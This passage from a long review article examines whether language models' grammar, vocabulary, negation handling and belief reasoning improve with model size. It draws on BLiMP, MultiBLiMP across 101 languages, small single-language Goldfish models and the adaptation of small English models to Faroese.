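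Larger models may have stopped improving on sentences that combine "there" with "each" partly because the test's intended answers are doubtful. Manna and colleagues find many of the sentences intended as good very strange, while many of those intended as bad are acceptable on another reading. For example, "There was each guest annoying Paul" is passable if "there" means a place that someone is pointing to.

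In other types, the answer is clear but the two sentences are badly matched. BLiMP contrasts "Robert has saluted" with the incomplete "Robert has gone to". Any English speaker would choose the first, but "saluted" is a rare word and "gone to" is a very common phrase. Manna and colleagues found the same imbalance in many pairs of this type, and set the type aside because a low score could simply reflect word frequency.

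Using AI to repair such tests creates another problem. Tang and Qu asked three recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) to check the English pairs and the Quebec French ones from *QFrBLiMP*. When the models chose the better sentence of each English pair, they caught only 9 to 20 percent of the pairs whose intended answer people did not support, while a single human judge caught 47 percent. The models also rejected many pairs that people had no trouble with.

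Those rejected pairs were unusually hard for language models. Tang and Qu scored ten open models with 1.5B to 9B parameters on the pairs that people supported. Accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs rejected by the checker they had chosen in advance than on those it accepted. Removing all the rejected pairs raised the models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Cleaning a benchmark this way would remove many of the constructions that models still get wrong, moving the models' scores closer to the ceiling without any improvement in their grammar.

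## Do vocabulary and meaning follow the same curve as grammar?

Tests of vocabulary and meaning use different material from BLiMP and often different scoring methods. When their curves differ from BLiMP's, the difference may come from the ability being tested or from the test itself.

### Telling real words from invented ones

In a lexical decision test, a person or a model has to pick the real word from a pair such as "sending" and "monding". In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) built 2,000 such pairs, half from common words and half from rare ones. A program generated the invented words, keeping the length and typical syllables of the originals. The string with the lower surprisal after a blank space counts as the model's choice. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also put the words into sentences from film subtitles, either ones where the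 real word belonged or random ones.

They tested the Pythia models and ran BLiMP on them as well.

| Model (percent correct) | BLiMP | Common words, alone | Rare words, alone | Common words, fitting sentence | Common words, random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 65.9 | 66.6 | 62.5 | 90.5 | 71.4 |
| Pythia 70M | 73.3 | 72.5 | 68.8 | 94.5 | 77.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 77.5 | 77.8 | 73.0 | 96.4 | 78.0 |
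| Pythia 410M | 81.6 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 97.7 | 77.1 |
| Pythia 1B | 82.2 | 87.5 | 83.2 | 97.7 | 76.6 |

Up to 410M parameters, scores on BLiMP and on isolated common words rose at nearly the same rate, by about 15 points each. Between 410M and 1B, the word score rose by 5.6 points and BLiMP by only 0.6. The 1.4B model did no better than the 1B model on BLiMP (81.9 percent) and hardly better on common words (87.8). With 1,000 pairs in each set, chance would shift a score by about two points, so the extra gain on words is probably real, but it appears only between the 410M and 1B models.

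The other two columns show how much the curve depends on the set-up. When the real word fits the sentence, scores are close to the ceiling by 410M. In random sentences, they stop rising at 160M and stay about 20 points lower. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that the models' predictions depend strongly on the preceding words, so a real word that does not fit has little advantage over an invented one.

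#### Words, tokens and letters

Bunzeck and Zarrieß also trained small models on 10M words of text using single characters as tokens, instead of words and parts of words. One with 0.49M parameters scored 97.6 percent on common words, about ten points above Pythia 1.4B, and 83.0 percent on rare ones, but its BLiMP score was 52.7, close to chance. A 22M-parameter character model reached 99.0 percent on common words and 93.3 on rare ones, but only 62.1 on BLiMP. Recognising English words therefore takes very few parameters when the tokens are single characters, and it can come well before grammar.

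Part of the word-based models' trouble may come from the scoring, which averages surprisal over a string's tokens. In an invented example, "sending" is one token with a probability of 0.00002, while "monding" is split into "mond", with a probability of 0.000002, and "ing", with a probability of 0.2. "Monding" is less probable as a whole, but the predictable "ing" gives it a lower average surprisal than "sending".

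| String | Surprisal of each token | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| sending | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| monding | 13.1 and 1.6 | 14.7 | 7.4 |

The real word has the lower total, but the invented one has the lower average because its ending is easy to predict. Common words are more likely to be single tokens, so this could explain why a word-based GPT-2 model scored 79.1 percent on rare words and only 35.6 percent on common ones. It doesn't explain why the Pythia models did better on common words than on rare ones. Character models avoid the problem because both strings in a pair have the same number of letters.

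Tokenisation can also make a model look better than it is. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, compared how well Pythia 160M predicted real words and impossible letter strings. The model predicted real words far better before it had learned anything, because its tokeniser broke the impossible strings into many more pieces. Correcting for the number of tokens made the gap much smaller, and the corrected gap grew from 1.48 to 1.85 bits per byte during training.

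*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained on 10M and 100M words. The models were almost always right when the real word was a single token, less often when it was split into several, and near or below chance on a set of pairs in which the invented word looked especially like a real one. Lexical decision therefore measures partly whether a string looks like a word and partly whether it appeared in the training data, neither of which requires learning what the word means.

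### Inflecting and deriving new words

Inflection produces different forms of one word, such as "listens" and "listened", while derivation produces new words from it, such as "listener" and "listenable". These examples come from *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023).

In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tracked word forms during the training of Pythia models with 70M to 12B parameters and of OLMo 3 7B. They compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong form after the same short opening, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". The full stop rules out continuations such as "I love book clubs", where "book" would be correct.

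On these simple items, the Pythia model with 70M parameters seems to learn at about the same stage as the 12B model, which is about 170 times its size. Both began to learn the forms by about 100M training tokens, and the curves levelled off between 1B and 10B tokens. By then, the Pythia and OLMo models gave the right form roughly 30 to 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

A model could memorize "books", though, so researchers also use invented words. The method goes back to 1958, when the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a creature called a wug and asked what two of them were called. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), models mostly scored above 80 to 90 percent on the grammar of sentences with invented nouns, probably because they treated a final "s" as a sign of the plural.

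*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports a stricter test of how three models choose between "a" and "an". The researchers gave a token that had never appeared in training an artificial internal representation, and varied only the part that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from other words. They then asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" with this token at the end. Changing that one part strongly shifted all three models between "a" and "an". The models cannot have memorised an article for a token that never appeared in training, so they must have learned something general about sounds.

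Irregular patterns are harder. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares models with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs. Both had to produce a third form of each verb from two given forms, as one might derive "pongas" from "pongo" and "ponga". The models learned the irregular pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to the invented verbs as people did.

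These experiments with invented words compare different words or model designs rather than a range of model sizes. They show that some models can apply a regular rule to a new word, but not how many parameters a model needs to do so.

### Telling word senses apart

Most of the 23 released models scored near chance on Word-in-Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. In *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025) trained models on examples of the task instead of asking them a question. The models learned to represent the word's two uses as similar if the sense was the same and as different if it was not.

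XLM-R, an older multilingual model that fills gaps in text using the words on both sides, scored 89.2 percent on one English collection after 8,750 English training examples. It scored 68.9 percent on another, so results depend heavily on the choice of items. Llama 3 8B is much larger but generally scored 5 to 10 points lower than XLM-R, possibly because its representation of a word reflects only the text before it. The words that show which meaning is intended often come later, as in "The bank raised its fees".

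This result makes it hard to attribute the released models' near-chance scores to their size. But training on the task also taught XLM-R how to do it, so the 89 percent score measures what the model can learn to do with its knowledge of words.

### Entailment and negation

Entailment scores generally rise with size, as they did in the Qwen2.5 family, though the gains shrink. Negation has a more complicated history.

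#### The reports that larger models do worse

According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six collections of negated sentences. Larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, and were sometimes less sensitive to the word "not". Only training models to follow instructions reduced the problem.

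When scores fall as models get larger, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that this can occur when a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one. A small model favors the wrong answer only weakly, so it answers almost at random. A larger model has learned the misleading association better, so it chooses the wrong answer more often and scores below chance. Larger models would then fail because they predict ordinary text better, even if they have learned as much about "not" as smaller ones.

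#### Where negation stands in 2026

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions from six existing tests in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, turning "What is the capital of Spain?" into "What is not the capital of Spain?" They then checked whether a model's answer changed, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. The figures are for Gemma 3, a family of chat models from Google.

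| Test (percent of answers changed) | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 40.8 | 58.1 | 68.2 |
| RippleEdits (facts) | 14.1 | 31.1 | 44.8 |
| PhantomWiki (reasoning) | 66.4 | 50.4 | 70.1 |
| SynthWorlds (reasoning) | 35.0 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| GQA (pictures) | 46.3 | 58.3 | 77.5 |
| PTR (pictures) | 31.8 | 44.4 | 72.5 |
| Average | 39.1 | 47.4 | 62.6 |

This model family no longer shows inverse scaling. The average score rises by 23.5 points with a less than sevenfold increase in parameters, and the second step up in size adds more than the first. Without the picture tests, the average still rises from 39 to 57. When the models changed their answer, they nearly always named something of the right kind, such as another city.

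The share of answers changed remains low. The 27B model still repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases, and two commercial models did no better. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 60.3 percent of its answers and GPT-5.6 Luna changed 48.0 percent. Model family also matters, since Llama 3.1 8B changed only 28.9 percent, fewer than the smallest Gemma.

The old explanation may still apply in part. Yoon and colleagues found that models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it. A larger model has learned more facts and may have higher confidence in them, which would make it more likely to repeat "Madrid". Increasing size could therefore both improve and impair how a model handles negation, and in Gemma 3 the improvement is larger.

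The questions are also strange. Few people ask what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who typed that might well have made a mistake, so some repeated answers may be guesses at what the user meant.

#### Noticing "not" and acting on it

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested base models of about 7 billion parameters, rather than chat models, and used sentence beginnings instead of questions. For example, it compared the probabilities of "dog" and "frog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Six models gave the correct word the higher probability in 92 to 97 percent of the positive versions but in only 45 to 58 percent of the negated ones.

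Yet in at least 95 percent of cases, "not" shifted the odds in the right direction. In an invented example, "frog" might be 100 times as probable as "dog" in the positive version and only twice as probable in the negated one. The model has responded strongly to "not", but it still ranks the wrong word first.

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' later layers, which promote words associated with "amphibian" regardless of the negation. When they stopped those layers from drawing on the rest of the sentence, Mistral 7B's accuracy on negated sentences rose from 45 to 66 percent. They chose which layer to start from after seeing the results, so the gain is slightly overstated. Accuracy also improved greatly when they compared the average scores of several right and several wrong answers. "Dog" is only one of many animals that are not amphibians, so a model should not be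 marked wrong for favoring another correct answer, such as "cat".

According to *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), multilingual models translate negation reliably, and researchers could add or remove negation in one language using an internal pattern extracted from another. Translating "not" may be easier for models than using it to rule out an answer.

Training on suitable text can improve how a model handles negation without adding parameters, as it can for rare constructions in BLiMP. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026), training Qwen2-0.5B further on text with negative prefixes and suffixes, as in "unhappy", raised its score on NeQA, a set of negated questions, by 12.5 percent. Two entailment tests with negation remained much harder, even for larger models.

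### Concepts and their properties

Someone who learns that a wug is a bird will expect it to have feathers. Tests of property inheritance check whether a model extends what it knows about a kind to a new member or a new kind. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes such a test. The researchers trained models on text in which each noun went with a particular feature, such as a shape, then compared the probabilities the models gave to two shapes for a new noun. The models could retrieve the features of nouns they had seen in training but did not extend the general pattern to new nouns. The study did not vary model size.

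Other tests of concepts compare model sizes, with mixed results. Saldaña Ulloa tested whether Pythia's internal representations of objects reflect people's judgments of the objects' size. The correlation rose with model size and reached 0.83, compared with 0.51 for simple counts of words that occur together. For a second property, lightness, Pythia did no better than the word counts.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tests whether models assign lower probability to impossible events than to merely unlikely ones. A pair might contrast "The surgeon was thanked by the plumber" with "The surgeon was thanked by the scalpel". Only the first can happen, but "scalpel" is more closely related to "surgeon". In several model families, smaller models did better on such pairs. BLOOM models with 560M to 1.7B parameters beat those with 3B and 7B, and a 1.3B version of mGPT beat the 13B one. This looks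 like the inverse scaling once reported for negation, where a strong word association also favors the wrong answer.

### Form and meaning in the same models

The most useful studies test grammar and meaning in the same model family, because comparisons across different models mix differences between the skills with differences between the models. Saldaña Ulloa gave six Pythia models a sample of BLiMP and three tests of functional competence. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two methods would achieve a practical goal. The situation-tracking test checks whether it can follow where people and things are, and the absurdity test contrasts sensible statements with absurd ones. The last column gives the mean of the three functional scores.

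| Model (percent correct) | BLiMP | PIQA | Situation tracking | Absurdity | Functional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 69.5 | 59.6 | 52.5 | 100 | 70.7 |
| Pythia 70M | 71.8 | 57.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 63.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 74.4 | 61.6 | 42.5 | 100 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 410M | 80.5 | 67.0 | 71.7 | 100 | 79.6 |
| Pythia 1B | 80.6 | 69.2 | 72.5 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 82.4 | 68.8 | 58.3 | 100 | 75.7 |

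Saldaña Ulloa concludes that form comes before meaning, citing a 6.7-point gap between the formal and functional means at 1.4B. Results at the other model sizes give that conclusion little support. The two means are equal at 1B, and the functional mean is slightly higher at 14M. The gap at 1.4B exists because the situation tracking score fell by 14 points from the next smaller model. That test has few items, which Saldaña Ulloa wrote from templates, and its scores are uncertain by about nine points either way. Every model gets a perfect score on the absurdity test, which is included in the mean, so that test cannot show any growth.

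PIQA, the most informative of the three, flattens at about the same size as BLiMP but at a lower score. From 14M to 410M, PIQA gains 7 points and BLiMP gains 11. From 410M to 1.4B, each gains about 2 more points.

#### Beliefs in OLMo 2

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* offers a clearer contrast. In its false-belief test, Ed leaves his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. Ed should expect the keys in the hall if he didn't see her move them, and in the study if he did, which makes it a true-belief question. The text ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two places. The last column averages the other four.

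| Model (percent correct) | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 25.0 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 51.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 | 56.2 | 100 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 54.2 | 93.8 | 89.6 | 18.8 | 64.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 83.3 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 35.4 | 72.9 |

The average rises 21 points from the 1B model to the 32B model, while the same family's BLiMP scores stay between 81 and 82 percent. Both tests use direct scoring, so asking the models questions does not explain the difference.

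False-belief scores alone would exaggerate the improvement. The 32B model answered 97.9 percent of the false-belief questions with "thinks" correctly, but only 35.4 percent of the matching true-belief questions, because it often chose the original place even when Ed had seen the move. The researchers attribute this to the verb, since people tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false and "knows" it when it is true. The larger models seem to have learned this cue and to follow it even when the story contradicts it, so their knowledge of the word's meaning interferes with understanding the passage.

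The same paper compares the two abilities during training. The 7B model passed 80 percent on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance (50 percent) on the belief test. The belief score appears to combine true and false beliefs, since the model answered only about 30 percent of the false-belief questions correctly at the end of training. The two thresholds also differ, so the twelvefold difference in tokens shows that grammar came earlier but not by how much.

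#### Word forms and stable representations

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also conclude that models learn form before meaning. In Pythia, word forms settled by 10B training tokens, while what they call semantics settled only after 100B. In OLMo 3, word forms settled between 10B and 100B tokens, and semantics at about 2 trillion.

Their measure of semantics is how closely a model's internal representation of a word resembles the one it has at the end of training. This shows when representations stop changing, not when they capture a word's meaning. A model could use "dog" correctly long before its representation of the word stopped changing. The late date may partly reflect the length of training. Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens and OLMo 3 on 5.9 trillion, but both models' representations settled about a third of the way through. If learning what words mean took a fixed amount of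 text, OLMo 3's should have settled after a much smaller fraction of its training.

### What a fair comparison would need

Like entailment tests, PIQA and the belief test measure more than meaning. PIQA also requires knowledge of how objects behave, and the belief test requires reasoning about people. Scores on any of these tests could rise because models know more, even if their grasp of sentence meaning stays the same. BLiMP requires little such knowledge or reasoning, so its flat curve and the other tests' rising curves measure different kinds of ability.

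Yoon and colleagues solve part of the problem by negating only questions that the model can already answer. Using invented facts would solve more of it. A minimal pair for meaning could follow "All daxes are blue. All feps are red. Tom's pet is a dax." with either "Tom's pet is blue" or "Tom's pet is red", and the test would compare the probabilities of the two endings. No fact from the training text helps, and because both colours have already appeared, repeating a familiar word is not enough. Swapping the colours in half the items would cancel a preference for "blue", just as the true-belief questions exposed the preference that goes with "thinks". The order of the sentences would also have to vary. The test would still require combining two statements, which some would count as reasoning, but it would not need a question format.

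The scores would also need a common scale. One option is to express them as a share of the distance from chance to human accuracy:

share = (model's score − chance) ÷ (human score − chance)

Pythia 1.4B scores 82.4 percent on BLiMP, where chance is 50 percent and individual people score 88.6 percent, so it covers 84 percent of the distance from chance to human performance. Saldaña Ulloa's situation-tracking items have no human score, so we can't tell whether a score of 58 percent on them is further behind. Finding out whether meaning follows the same curve as grammar would require human scores for every test, models trained on the same text, and model sizes well past 1.4B, where Pythia's comparison of form and meaning stops.

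## Do small models do as well in languages other than English?

Nearly all the flat curves so far come from English, which has more text online than any other language. Small models may learn English agreement because agreement needs few parameters, or because they see so many examples of it. If few parameters are enough, small models should also do well in Estonian or Welsh, given a reasonable amount of text. If they need the abundance of examples that English provides, they should do worse in languages with little text.

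### Agreement in 101 languages

Agreement means that one word changes its form to match another. English has little of it, and most English verbs have only two present-tense forms, such as "read" and "reads". An Estonian verb has six, one for each combination of person (the speaker, the person addressed or someone else) and number (singular or plural), so *loen* means "I read" and *loeme* means "we read". Some languages also mark gender. In French, a participle after *être* ("to be") matches its subject, so "fallen" is *tombé* for a boy and *tombée* for a girl.

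*MultiBLiMP 1.0* contains 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages that all test whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. A program built them from two existing resources. In Universal Dependencies, linguists have annotated sentences in 168 languages with each word's grammatical role and features. UniMorph lists word forms and their features. For example, "saw" can be the past tense of "see" or a singular noun.

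The program first looks for sentences in which the annotation links a subject to a verb. It then checks whether the language requires the two to match, because agreement is optional in some languages. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9 percent of the time in Dutch but 16.1 percent in Turkish. A Turkish speaker can say "the boys walk" with either form of the verb and usually chooses the singular. A pair that treated the singular as an error would penalise a model for preferring a correct sentence, so the program drops it. It keeps Turkish pairs with singular subjects, where the verb is almost always singular too.

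Next, the program changes the verb's person, number or gender, which turns "The boy walks" into "The boy walk". Finally, it keeps at most 100 pairs for each kind of agreement and word order, favouring unusual sentences so that common verbs do not dominate.

This method covers far more languages than linguists could by hand, but the quality of the pairs varies. The program discards a kind of agreement only when the annotated sentences give clear evidence against it, so doubtful cases stay in. Fourteen of the 101 languages had too few sentences to confirm any kind of agreement statistically. Some sets are also tiny, such as the nine pairs for Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil. None of the large models got more than one of those nine right. Random guessing would usually do better, so the pairs may be faulty. The researchers only spot-checked the pairs, and there are no human scores to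 compare with.

### From 8 to 70 billion parameters

The researchers tested 42 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, counting base and chat versions separately. They fitted a regression that predicted a model's average accuracy from its size, its family and whether it had gone through post-training. Together, these three factors accounted for 94 percent of the variation in accuracy, and larger models did significantly better.

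The coefficient for size is 4.30, but the researchers do not give its unit. It can't mean 4.30 points per billion parameters, because the step from 8B to 70B would then add 267 points to a score that cannot exceed 100. The unit is probably a logarithm of size, since they plot accuracy on a logarithmic axis. The two usual logarithms give quite different gains for that step:

natural logarithm: 4.30 × ln(70 ÷ 8) = 9.3 points

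base-10 logarithm: 4.30 × log₁₀(70 ÷ 8) = 4.1 points

Llama 3 gained 3.3 points between 8B and 70B, which fits the base-10 logarithm better. That base would mean a gain of about 4 points per tenfold increase in size. The comparison doesn't settle the question, because the regression also covers much smaller models, where the gains may be steeper.

The Llama 3 comparison is easier to interpret than the regression because Meta trained both sizes on about the same amount of text. The researchers sorted the languages by how common they are in Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web.

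| Languages (percent correct) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least common 60 percent | 77.2 | 81.1 | 3.9 | 17% |
| Middle 30 percent | 90.3 | 93.9 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Most common 10 percent | 96.2 | 97.8 | 1.6 | 42% |
| All | 86.9 | 90.2 | 3.3 | 25% |
| English alone | 99.4 | 99.0 | −0.4 | none |

The 70B model was significantly better in 48 languages and significantly worse in none. With 101 languages and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about five significant differences, some of them losses for the 70B model, so this pattern is very unlikely to be luck.

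Scores rose by the most points in the least common languages, but the larger model removed only a sixth of the errors there, compared with more than two fifths in the most common languages. Measured by the share of errors removed, size therefore seems to help most where a model already has a fair amount of text to learn from, even though scores there were already high and could rise by fewer points.

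The overall averages also somewhat overstate how well the models do across languages. If every language counted equally, the three groups would average about 83 percent at 8B, not 86.9. The published average probably gives more weight to languages with many test pairs, and most of those languages have plenty of text.

#### A plateau in English and a slope in Estonian

Between the same two Llama models, linguistic competence levels off in one language and rises steeply in another. The table also includes the largest models from three other families and, for each language, a small model trained only on that language.

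| Language (percent correct) | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | EuroLLM 9B | OLMo 2 32B | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.4 |
| Russian | 97.4 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Estonian | 79.6 | 86.7 | 95.4 | 94.4 | 71.3 | 96.2 |
| Icelandic | 85.3 | 91.0 | 96.0 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 98.4 |
| Faroese | 79.7 | 88.4 | 94.8 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 99.6 |
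| Northern Sámi | 68.2 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 96.9 |

There are 770 English pairs, so the drop from 99.4 to 99.0 percent is a difference of three pairs. English accuracy is at its ceiling by 8B. In Estonian, the larger model gained 7.1 points on 2,575 pairs, which is about 180 more correct answers and a third fewer errors. Someone who tested these models only in English would conclude that agreement levels off by 8B and would miss the large improvement in Estonian.

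Having more verb forms to learn does not seem to be much of an obstacle when there is plenty of text, so Estonian's richer verb forms alone may not explain its weaker results. Russian verbs also change for person and number, and for gender in the past tense, but Llama 3 8B still scored 97.4 percent in Russian. It scored 99.3 percent in Hindi, where verbs also mark gender, and the 70B model did no better.

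A regression predicting how strongly a model preferred the correct sentence in each pair gives some idea of what makes agreement hard. Preferences were weaker when a noun with the wrong person, number or gender stood between the subject and the verb, as in English, and when the model assigned the whole sentence a low probability. A greater distance between subject and verb did not weaken them. Agreement in person was the easiest kind, perhaps because first- and second-person subjects are nearly always one of a few pronouns, whereas number and gender depend on thousands of nouns.

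### Small models that know one language

The last column of the table is the most surprising. Goldfish is a suite of small models, each trained on up to one gigabyte of text in a single language. It covers 70 of the 101 languages.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* gives the size of the Goldfish models as 125M parameters in its table of results but 500M in the text. The smaller figure is probably right, because the new English models that Kunz (2026) trained with the Goldfish recipe in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* have 125M parameters. If so, Llama 3 70B is 560 times as large as a Goldfish model.

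In 14 languages, the Goldfish model was significantly better than every large model it was compared with. The languages include Albanian, Catalan, Faroese, Icelandic, Marathi, Northern Sámi, Welsh and Wolof. The researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, so a few of the 14 results could be due to chance, but ten have p-values of 0.004 or less. Some of the gaps are large. In Wolof, the Goldfish model scored 97.0 percent and the best large model scored 86.1 percent. In Northern Sámi, the gap was 24 points.

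The Goldfish average of 93.8 percent isn't comparable with Llama 3 70B's 90.2, because large models do badly on many of the languages that have no Goldfish model. On the 70 shared languages, Llama 3 70B averaged 92.6 percent and Gemma 3 27B averaged 93.2, so the small models are still slightly ahead.

Small models do not do better in every language. In English, Goldfish scored 3 points below Llama 3 70B, and it also did worse in Russian and Spanish. Llama 3 70B did best in Latin and Sanskrit, both of which have a Goldfish model. The small models are most clearly better in living languages that have enough text to train a small model but make up a tiny part of a large model's training data.

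Since 125M parameters are enough to reach 97 percent on agreement in Northern Sámi, a model with 27 billion parameters that scores 72.5 percent doesn't lack the capacity to learn agreement in that one language. Its lower score must come from something about learning Northern Sámi alongside many other languages.

### What holds the large models back?

#### The share of the training text

The simplest explanation is that a large multilingual model is trained on too little text in the language. The regression on single pairs supports this. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B had stronger preferences in languages that are more common on the web, but Goldfish, which is trained on similar amounts of text in each language, did not. If agreement were harder in less common languages, Goldfish's preferences should have been weaker in them too.

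Comparisons between developers support the same conclusion. Gemma 3, which Google trained on a balanced mixture of 140 languages, matched Llama 3 70B overall with fewer than half as many parameters, and scored 2.4 points higher in the middle group of languages. EuroLLM 9B, trained mainly on European languages, scored 7.7 points higher than Llama 3 70B in Estonian, one of its training languages, but 23 points lower in Icelandic, which it was not trained on. OLMo 2 32B had the highest English score in the table and one of the lowest in Estonian. For a particular language, the choice of training text can matter more than an eightfold difference in size.

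The frequencies come from Common Crawl and only estimate what the developers used, since most developers don't publish their training data. The models also differ in other ways. These comparisons make a language's share of the training text a likely cause, but they can't measure its effect.

#### Shared capacity

A multilingual model also has to fit all its languages into one set of parameters. Researchers call the resulting loss in each language the "curse of multilinguality". Chang, Arnett and colleagues, who later built Goldfish, ran the most thorough experiment on it in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023). They trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each model had a target language, and most also trained on text from ten others. The researchers varied the size of the model, the amount of text in the target language and in the other languages, and how similar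 those languages were to the target.

They expressed each multilingual model's performance as the amount of text a model trained only on the target language would need to match it. To estimate that amount, they trained models on different amounts of the target language alone and fitted a curve to how well those models predicted new text. Some of their largest multilingual models, with about 45M parameters, trained on one billion tokens of the target language and one billion of others. On average, these models did only as well as a model trained on about 370 million tokens of the target language alone, so adding the other languages was equivalent to losing 63 percent of the target-language text. In the smallest models, with about 9M parameters, it was equivalent to losing 88 percent.

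The other languages helped when the target language had only one million tokens. In the best case, they helped as much as 33 percent more text in that language for the largest models and 12 percent more for the smallest. Similar languages helped more, and similarity in grammar mattered more than shared vocabulary. The benefit stopped growing after about 100 million added tokens.

Larger models handled the mixture better in both situations. Chang and colleagues attribute the losses to limited capacity, which would explain why Llama 3 improves in many languages between 8B and 70B. But even the 8B model may have enough capacity for agreement in English.

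But their largest model was about 180 times smaller than Llama 3 8B, and they measured how well models predicted text, not grammar. A more recent experiment suggests that models well below 8B have enough capacity to learn agreement, at least with a handful of languages. Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, trained a 1.7B model on nine languages. Half of the text was English, and the other eight languages split the rest equally. After 9.5 billion tokens, the model scored above 90 percent on the MultiBLiMP pairs in each of the six languages that the two datasets share (English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). It had seen only about 600 million tokens of each language except English.

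Those six languages are all fairly similar and have plenty of good text. A 1.7B model trained on a hundred unrelated languages might do worse. Still, a language's small share of the training text is not a problem in itself if it amounts to several hundred million tokens. A language with only a few million tokens online cannot reach that amount unless the model sees the same text many times.

#### Tokens and translations

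How a model divides words into tokens may also matter. Large multilingual models use one list of tokens for all their languages, and the list tends to favour the languages with the most text, so words in other languages break into more pieces. In the regression on single pairs, models were more likely to choose the wrong sentence when the correct verb form had more pieces than the incorrect one, as expected from a score that penalises extra tokens.

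Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Goldfish models showed the same effect, although each has a token list made for its own language. Words that break into many pieces also tend to be rare, so rarity may explain part of the effect. Chang and colleagues kept the tokenization of each target language the same, and adding other languages still hurt performance.

Text quality is also a problem, because much of what is online in less common languages is machine translation. To test the effect on grammar, Kunz trained 125M-parameter models on English text that a larger model had translated from 24 other languages. A model trained on one gigabyte of ordinary English scored 75.4 percent on BLiMP, compared with 74.4 percent for the same amount of text translated from Swedish and 70.9 percent for text translated from Arabic. Translating into English is easier than translating into a small language,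 so the loss is probably greater for a language like Faroese. A larger model would have the same problem, because it would learn from the same text.

### Teaching Faroese to an English model

About 70,000 people speak Faroese, a relative of Icelandic. In *Family Matters*, Kunz, Debess and Simonsen (2025) adapted two English models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-360M, to Faroese. They first trained most versions on one or more other Scandinavian languages, then trained every version for five passes over a corpus of about 95 million Faroese tokens. They compared these models with Apertus-8B, a multilingual model many times larger.

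They also built two sets of minimal pairs. One covers grammar and includes the Faroese part of MultiBLiMP, sentences with missing words, swapped words or misplaced verbs, and pairs of machine translations in which one has more errors than the other. The other set covers comprehension. For some pairs, the model has to assign a higher probability to the correct answer to a question about a passage than to a wrong answer taken from the same passage.

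The scores below are for models that learned Icelandic before Faroese. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

| Faroese test (percent correct) | Adapted 135M | Adapted 360M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb placement | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.8 |
| Better of two translations | 77.2 | 79.5 | 69.2 |
| Average of five grammar tests | 92.0 | 93.1 | 87.2 |
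| Questions with a shuffled wrong answer | 64.0 | 81.9 | 95.4 |
| Questions with a carefully chosen wrong answer | 56.9 | 72.8 | 97.4 |
| Average of five comprehension tests | 63.0 | 75.4 | 76.8 |

Before the extra training, the two SmolLM2 models averaged 57 and 61 percent on the grammar tests, not far above chance. Afterwards, both did better than the 8B model on those tests. Going from 135M to 360M parameters added only about one point in grammar but 12 points in comprehension. The 8B model was still far ahead on the two kinds of question. English shows the same contrast between grammar and meaning.

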